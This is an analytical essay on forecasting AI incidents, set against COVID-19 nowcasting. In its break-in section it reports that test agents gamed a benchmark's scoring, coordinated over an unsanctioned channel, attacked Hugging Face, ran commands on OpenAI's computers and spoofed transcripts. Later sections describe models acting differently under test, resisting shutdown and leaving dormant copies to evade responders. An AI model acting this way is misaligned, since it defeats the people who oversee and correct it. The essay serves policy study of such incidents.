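These four cases are prominent ones, not a random sample. They exclude any incident that a company caught early and never disclosed, so they cannot show how often AI incidents happen or how often forecasters miss them. AI companies held the decisive data in two of the four, the break-in and the cryptographic weaknesses. Even in a random sample, two out of four would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 93%.

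The cases are also connected. Recorded flaws have surged because AI is getting better at finding them, and the rush to fix them may have contributed to at least one of the outages.

A single case can still prove that something is possible, such as outsiders waiting six weeks for a reliable count. It can also show where a delay came from.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in its own closed environment. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Greenblatt's (2026) shorter post of the same title reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and within four hours found a general way to cheat on the test. noze's *The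 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, so nobody outside the company could count the agents without its permission. Outsiders had no equivalent of the exported cases that let Imperial's team estimate the size of the Wuhan outbreak within days. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period it covers. Most of that time presumably went on analysis, review and arranging access.

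A faster outside estimate would still have come too late to help. If use of the board had grown exponentially from one agent to 1,200 over seven days, it would have doubled about every 16 hours. Data delayed by five to seven days, as it was for British modellers in March 2020, would have arrived as the incident was ending. Only OpenAI's staff could have made a useful forecast during that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

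The count of 1,200 also depends on the dates the investigation covered. Greenblatt gives the period as 7 to 13 July and says that OpenAI defined it, while the version of the report on Redwood's website, by Wijk and colleagues, gives 26 June to 13 July. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of a further episode on 19 July, outside both periods, in which five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what they note, but that statement cannot cover events they were not asked to examine.

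The motive is less certain than the count, because the investigators had to infer it from what the agents wrote. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Epidemiologists in 2020 had to correct for late and missing records, but not for records falsified to mislead them.

METR called for independent investigations of root causes, such as whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Counting the incidents, which is quicker, seems worth separating from explaining them, as doctors separate a case count from a study of how a disease works.

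California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A written estimate, made before the test, of how likely the agents were to escape would be good evidence of whether the attack was foreseeable.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

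On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

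The public had already heard most of this in pieces. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA and two other agencies said on the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". These messages are compatible if the danger is serious but some years away, though the agencies gave no time scale. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that some people took the NSA's statement to mean that all cryptography was broken, and others that everything was fine. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in security companies soared.

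### What outsiders inferred

The first outside estimate came within hours, on the evening of 2 December, when Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, a method that secures much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this largely on which algorithms the NSA had told operators to look for. This was in effect a nowcast from indirect evidence, much like the Imperial team's estimate of the size of the Wuhan outbreak from three travellers.

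His evidence was weaker than theirs, though. Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one off its list doesn't mean that it is insecure. Suppose that someone had thought there was a 30% chance that these curves were the problem, and that the NSA would have flagged them 95% of the time if they were and 60% of the time if they were not. The flag should then raise the probability only to

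$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = 40\%$$

The figures are invented, but any plausible figures would produce a modest change, because the NSA had reasons to flag the curves either way. Valsorda also argued that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several later hints, including a report by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too. He soon backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines instead, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). The Financial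 Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026). The agreement among several people about P-256 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were reading the same guidance and one another's posts.

Even a forecaster who guessed the algorithm correctly would not know how severe the weakness was. Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it needs less work than its designers intended. P-256 should offer 128 bits of security, meaning that an attacker needs about 2^128 steps, and each bit lost halves the work. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years at 100 bits, but only 18 seconds at 64 bits. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) concedes that nobody outside knows how far the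 weakness extends.

### What officials could advise without the methods

| Organisation | Advice or plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should move to post-quantum methods and remove unapproved ones. Larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap. | Speed up immediately |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards | Organisations should speed up, starting with high-risk systems. | A faster timetable will follow |
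| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency | Organisations should treat existing deadlines as compulsory. The public should not worry about bank accounts. | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They will move their own systems. | First half of 2027 |

Officials could give this advice because a replacement already existed, and the companies say it does not share the weaknesses. Moving to it makes sense regardless of which older algorithm is weak or how weak it is. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also gives general guidance on building systems that can change algorithms, which would help even if the next discovery affected the replacement.

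The missing details mattered more for deciding what to do first. An organisation that can upgrade only a tenth of its systems this year needs to know which algorithm is weak and whether the stopgap is safe. It also needs to know how long it has, and the people with inside knowledge set very different deadlines. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and confirmed that it was new and valid. Yet Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency kept its existing timetable, whose deadline is more than three years after the companies'. Whitehouse expected that only states could exploit the weakness, which would justify a slower pace for most organisations. The companies are also more likely targets, and probably find it easier to change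 their own software than a hospital does.

Waiting to switch is risky even if nobody can use the attack yet. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and an organisation sends it with the old method in 2029, that method has to remain unbroken until 2039. But Soghoian argues that a rushed switch can bring down important systems.

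Outsiders can respond much faster when a method is published, as a result from July shows. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody was relying on HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no one. Publishing an attack on a method that millions of systems still use could help criminals before defenders had finished upgrading, so the companies' secrecy seems justified. It would have been easier to defend if they or the government had given a range for the cost of an attack, which would have helped defenders a great deal and attackers much less.

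The government also restricted further research. By 7 December, Soghoian was citing a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a first look at findings. These restrictions may keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they also slow the search for other weak algorithms. The companies' statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

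### The outages of 11–17 November

In one week, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press reports that the failures drew attention to AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

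Each organisation held its own logs, so outsiders could only count failures. Whether five in a week is surprising depends on how often such failures normally happen. The table assumes they occur independently at a steady average rate.

| Average number of major failures a week | Chance of five or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4% | 17% |
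| Two | 5% | 94% |

If major failures happen twice a week on average, a cluster like November's is almost certain to occur by chance every year, whereas at one a week it would be unusual but still far from proof of a common cause. Determining which rate is right would require a fixed definition of a major failure and a record of past ones. People also noticed this cluster only after it happened, which makes coincidences look more remarkable than they are.

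A statement that there is no evidence means little if the search was narrow, as it was under Britain's COVID-19 testing rules in February 2020. The organisations in November had much better reasons to look and could examine their own systems. Their findings are good evidence about each outage but weaker evidence about whether the outages were linked, because no company could detect a link from its own logs alone.

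The Associated Press did find an indirect connection to AI. Organisations were racing to fix flaws that AI had discovered, and hurried fixes can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of work. Anyone forecasting "outages caused by AI" would therefore have to say beforehand whether such cases count.

The decision to ground flights did not depend on settling any of this. A failed network was reason enough, whatever had caused it.

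### More recorded flaws and the harm they do

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

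The count of recorded flaws rose mainly because people searched harder, just as confirmed COVID-19 cases rose when Britain tested more in March 2020. A flaw usually exists for some time before anyone records it. Recording it raises the count, even if the developer then fixes the flaw and reduces the danger.

Harm can increase even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same. A 1.4% share means at most 700 exploited flaws in 2025, when fewer than 50,000 were recorded, and 1,400 out of 100,000 in 2026, so the number has roughly doubled. The 2026 share may also be an underestimate, as early fatality rates can be, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn.

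The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm either, because one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a thousand flaws in programs that few people use. Measuring harm would require counting compromised systems or losses, but victims hold much of that information and may prefer not to publish it.

The calculation also depends on how many flaws are fixed. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Progress elsewhere was slower. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total had therefore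 been fixed, although some of the reports may have been recent.

Organisations mostly responded by installing fixes faster. If attackers exploit only about one in 70 flaws, most of those fixes protect against attacks that would never have happened, and each has a small chance of causing an outage. Forecasts of the total number of flaws are easy to score because the total is public, but forecasts of which flaws attackers will use would help much more.

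### Warnings without probabilities

None of the main public warnings about AI and cybersecurity before these events can be scored for accuracy. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI-enabled attacks that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The break-in at Hugging Face came within weeks, but the agencies had warned about malicious people using AI, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The agencies also gave no probability, so their warning could have meant a 20% chance or a 90% chance.

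On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the companies expected attacks to grow in number and complexity. Attacks were already increasing, so this prediction did little more than extend the trend. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, which gives them an interest in the warning.

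Forecasters who did publish probabilities were answering other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced a dashboard on which several language models estimate the chance of catastrophes. The publication also cites experts who gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Those forecasts have dates, but a catastrophe would be much larger than any of the four events here. According to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, but that is a forecast of general progress, not of an incident.

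Some statements from December can be checked later. By July 2027 it should be clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI met their own deadline, and if the companies publish their methods, it will be clear whether Valsorda's conclusion about elliptic curves was right. But he wrote "likely" without giving a probability, so nobody will be able to say how well calibrated he was.

The June warning could have been specific without revealing secrets. The agencies could have given, for example, a 30% chance that an AI company would confirm by the end of September that its own agents had broken into another organisation's computers. Judging how well calibrated the agencies were would take a few dozen such forecasts.

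## Applying the COVID-19 findings to an AI crisis

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed ways for governments to detect an AI emergency, get expert advice and decide when to act. Governments have adopted only some of these ideas, mainly rules on reporting incidents.

### What the proposals ask for

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness for an early American plan, *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They proposed that the US government station inspectors inside AI companies and regularly interview the companies' staff. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, a role rather like SPI-M-O's in Britain.

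A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments still had no agreed warning signs to look for. The report, published by RAND, an American research organisation, covers loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. Detection relied mainly on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and models may behave differently when tested. There was also no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. The report recommends agreeing on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and regularly practising the procedures for raising an alarm.

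Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) offer criteria of this kind in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm.

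The July break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they coordinated without permission and attacked a real company, which suggests a much higher level. Epidemiologists avoid this problem with a case definition, an agreed rule for what to count. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have no workable shared definition of "loss of control".

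The warning levels are also not triggers, because they describe conditions without assigning an action to each. SAGE's two conditions of 28 January 2020 had the same weakness. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* comes closer to defining triggers. It proposes that a few events should start an international response before anyone has confirmed harm, which would be like acting on infections instead of waiting for deaths. One such event is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

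In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They conclude that governments respond best when institutions, expert networks and monitoring already exist, and they call the global response to COVID-19 "reactive improvisation". They want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in a crisis and governments to define triggers in advance. Three chosen cases are weak evidence for a general rule. They also judge responses mainly by whether lasting changes in governance followed, so the paper provides little evidence about early estimates or the decisions based on them.

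### Reporting rules and company promises

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Non-binding Chinese guidelines from September 2025 define four levels of severity and call on AI companies to monitor their services continuously.

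The European Union, California and New York have set deadlines for companies to report incidents. The table shows how much an incident that doubles every 12 hours would grow before each deadline.

| Rule | Deadline | Growth by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4-fold |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 16-fold |
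| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours, for safety incidents | 64-fold |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 5 days, for serious cybersecurity breaches | About 1,000-fold |

Companies can report sooner, and even late reports help governments learn from an incident. But a government that relied on these deadlines for warning could easily hear about a fast incident only after it was over.

AI companies have made promises that are closer to triggers. By December 2025, twelve had published frontier safety policies, which commit them to particular protections once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a level. That is a sensible trigger for something nobody can measure well. In February 2026, however, the company dropped its promise to pause development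 if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. One company's record proves little, but it suggests that triggers are easier to honour when they require smaller sacrifices.

### What exercises have found

In three exercises run by RAND and its partners, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials had no agreed triggers for a response and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the company's account of the risk. They also didn't know how exposed their countries' critical systems were, so they couldn't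 decide which to protect first.

American exercises revealed similar problems. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a scenario in which participants playing the president's security advisers faced a massive cyberattack and learned a week later in game time that rogue AI agents were responsible. The responses they favoured depended on whom they blamed, and a response suited to an attack by China did not suit one by terrorists or a rogue AI. They also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and believed the United States had none. The government would have needed data from the owners of the affected networks. In ten further exercises about an AI-designed virus, 119 participants ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues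 (2026), in *Infinite Potential*.

The US government has also run exercises with AI companies. The first, in June 2024, involved more than 50 experts, but officials did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than a dozen companies took part in an Army exercise in April 2026, described in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

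Exercises are good at exposing missing plans, but the scenario's writers decide much of what the players will find. If the scenario provides no independent test of a model, players will depend on the developer. The European exercises also cannot show whether triggers would have saved time, since no group had them. Organisers could test this by giving triggers to half the groups and comparing how long each half takes to act.

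### Where the comparison with COVID-19 holds

A digital attack can spread like an epidemic, but faster. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. If it had started from one computer and grown at a steady rate, the number of infections would have doubled about every 80 minutes. A fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier provided the equivalent of immunity.

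Errors in the estimated growth rate therefore still compound, but over hours instead of days. If a forecaster had thought that WannaCry infections were doubling every 100 minutes when they were doubling every 80, the forecast for 12 hours later would have been too low by a factor of 3.5.

The count of compromised systems depends on how hard investigators search, just as the count of COVID-19 cases depended on testing. Delay does harm in both kinds of crisis. During the WannaCry attack, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them soon enough.

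### Where it breaks down

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Victims of an attack have their own logs, so they could sometimes provide an outside check, as infected travellers did for Wuhan.

An attacker can switch methods within hours of being blocked, whereas a virus changes over months. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental incidents, which stop once someone breaks the connections that sustain them, from adversarial ones, in which the AI system works against the response. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end. This would resemble a second wave of an epidemic, except that the system could time its return for when people have stopped looking. A forecast of an adversarial incident is therefore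 reliable only until responders take the first serious countermeasure.

Epidemiologists could also use measurements from one country in another. For example, the time from infection to symptoms was much the same in Wuhan and London. Two AI incidents may not share any such quantity, so forecasters cannot reuse an R0 from the last one. They have to estimate growth from the current incident, and even then the growth rate can change abruptly. WannaCry stopped spreading by the evening of its first day because an independent researcher bought a domain name. A forecast that extrapolated from that afternoon's growth would have predicted far too many infections.

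Gruetzemacher notes that some AI incidents could unfold too fast for people to decide how to respond, and proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. A committee that meets twice a week, as an advisory group might in an epidemic, would be too slow for such incidents.

Capability jumps may have no growth phase. The weaknesses in cryptography announced in December 2026 did not spread from a few cases to many, so there was no doubling time to estimate. Officials needed to know how many systems used the weak methods and how long it would take to replace them.

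### Whether the comparison misleads

These differences could support a stronger objection, that borrowing epidemiologists' equations might only make guesses about AI look scientific. Epidemiologists had a well-tested theory of transmission and weeks of data from China, yet SAGE still got the doubling time wrong when it mattered most. AI forecasters have no such theory. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that control could fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and that a dangerous system may already be in wide use by the time anyone notices. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, warns that responding after an incident is detected may be inadequate for the most serious ones, however quickly they are detected.

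The objection rules out using epidemic models for AI incidents, but it is much weaker against findings that don't depend on how a disease spreads. For example, investigators find more cases of anything when they search more, and people in several fields have given uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. Advisers who don't know which options a minister is considering will answer the wrong question in any crisis.

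The objection is right about jumps with no growth phase. Early counts will not help with these, so governments have to prepare beforehand. The comparison with COVID-19 would do harm if it led officials to wait for a growth curve that never appears.

### An invented incident

Suppose an AI agent is breaking into computers through a flaw in a widely used service. Investigators had found 40 compromised systems by 22:00 on Monday and 90 by 10:00 on Tuesday. They think the 90 are about 15% of the total, which would make the total about 600. The forecast for Thursday morning depends on how that share changed overnight.

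| Detection share overnight | True number at 22:00 | Doubling time | Projection for 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell from 20% to 15% | 200 | 7.6 hours | 48,600 |
| Stayed at 15% | 267 | 10.3 hours | 15,400 |
| Rose from 10% to 15% | 400 | 20.5 hours | 3,000 |
| Rose from 6.7% to 15% | 600 | No growth | 600 |

All four rows fit the same two counts. In the second row, the total grows 2.25-fold every 12 hours, which multiplies 600 by about 26 over 48 hours. In the third, it grows 1.5-fold every 12 hours, which multiplies 600 by about 5. Being wrong about the present share matters less. If the share had stayed at 7.5% instead of 15%, the projection would only double.

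The adviser needs one range that covers these possibilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the present detection share is between 10% and 22.5%, and an 80% chance that it grew overnight by a factor of between 1 and 1.5. Counts this small also vary by chance. If these three errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a median projection of about 6,800 systems, with an 80% interval of 2,300 to 20,000. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about how the detection share changed.

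Investigators should next keep their search unchanged for six hours and count how many more compromised systems they find. They would find about 45 if the total is doubling every 10.3 hours, and about 20 if it is doubling every 20.5 hours. If each discovery is independent, using 30 as the dividing line would identify the wrong growth rate only 1% to 2% of the time. Investigators can also use logs to work out when each of the 90 systems was first compromised, as doctors record when symptoms began, though an attacker may have altered the logs.

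Whether to wait for the measurement depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose disconnecting the service stops the attack but does as much harm as 5,000 compromised systems, and that the two growth rates are equally likely.

| Decision | Total harm if growth is fast | If growth is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect now | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Measure for six hours, then disconnect only if growth is fast | 5,900 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
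| Never disconnect | 15,400 | 3,000 | 9,200 |

Waiting is best here because the measurement takes only about 0.6 of a doubling time. If it took 24 hours, the average would rise to about 5,500 and the advantage of waiting would almost disappear. In March 2020, SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks for reliable data, or roughly four to five doublings, so it was right to advise closing schools before the data arrived.

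### What the adviser should write

On these figures, the adviser could send this statement at 10:00 on Tuesday:

> We know of 90 compromised systems, up from 40 twelve hours ago, and estimate that there are about 600 in total (80% interval: 400 to 900). If nobody intervenes and the attacker does not change methods, we project about 7,000 by 10:00 on Thursday (80% interval: 2,000 to 20,000). The range is wide mainly because we do not know how much of the overnight rise came from better searching. Investigators will keep the search unchanged until 16:00. Operators should install the available fix now. They should disconnect the service at 16:00 if the search has found more than 30 new systems or if we have no reliable count by then, and immediately if the attack reaches a hospital or a power network.

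The statement labels its main number a projection and lists the assumptions beside it, so nobody can later mistake it for a forecast of what would happen after a disconnection. Experiments on how people respond to uncertainty suggest that giving a numerical range would reduce trust in the adviser only slightly. The instruction for what to do if a count is missing matters because late data would otherwise delay the decision, and an attacker might be able to cause that delay. If one team disagreed strongly with the estimate, the statement should also give that team's figure.

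### Evidence for four practices

One strong argument for agreeing on data access in advance is that British modellers in March 2020, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in and officials in the European and American exercises all had to wait for data or go without it. An agreement might not solve the problem, since Britain's data arrived late even though the country already had a national health service. An agreement should therefore specify what a company will send and how quickly. In the invented incident, the company would send the time when each system was compromised, the time when someone discovered the compromise and the number of systems searched. Without the number of systems searched, nobody can estimate how the detection share changed.

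Asking several independent teams for estimates has the best statistical support, from the Forecast Hub and the surveys of experts, though most of that evidence dates from after the first weeks. In an AI incident, only two or three teams may have access to the data, and any error in the data will affect all their estimates. The case for a deadline rests mainly on arithmetic and on one episode, in which SPI-M-O waited weeks for a second estimate of the infection fatality rate. At a doubling time of 10.3 hours, a two-hour deadline allows 14% growth, while waiting a day for agreement allows a fivefold rise. If only one team has answered by the deadline, the adviser should pass on its estimate and say that nobody has confirmed it.

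The evidence for triggers is moderate at best. SAGE's experience and the European exercises both suggest that officials lose time if they have not agreed what to do when a threshold is reached. There is little evidence that governments would act on a trigger when the action is expensive. Triggers worked in the suppression policies in *Report 9*, but only in a simulation that assumed the government would always act on them. A badly chosen trigger can also cause false alarms. If the trigger in the invented incident were "100 known systems", hiring more investigators could set it off. It is safer to base a trigger on a count from a search effort that stays the same, or on an event that needs no count, such as an attack on a hospital.

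Published scores clearly help identify whose forecast ranges to distrust, as the early checks on IHME's forecasts showed. It is less clear whether scoring makes forecasters better, because the experts in McAndrew and Reich's surveys began getting feedback just as their task became easier.

Teams could score their forecasts much sooner in an AI incident than in an epidemic. A team could check a six-hour forecast the same day and widen its next range if the outcome fell outside the first. Publishing forecasts during an attack might help the attacker, so an independent body could store them with a time stamp and release them later. Teams could start building a record now by forecasting ordinary security incidents, which are common. That record would show whether their ranges were usually too narrow, although an attack by a new kind of AI system might still surprise all of them.
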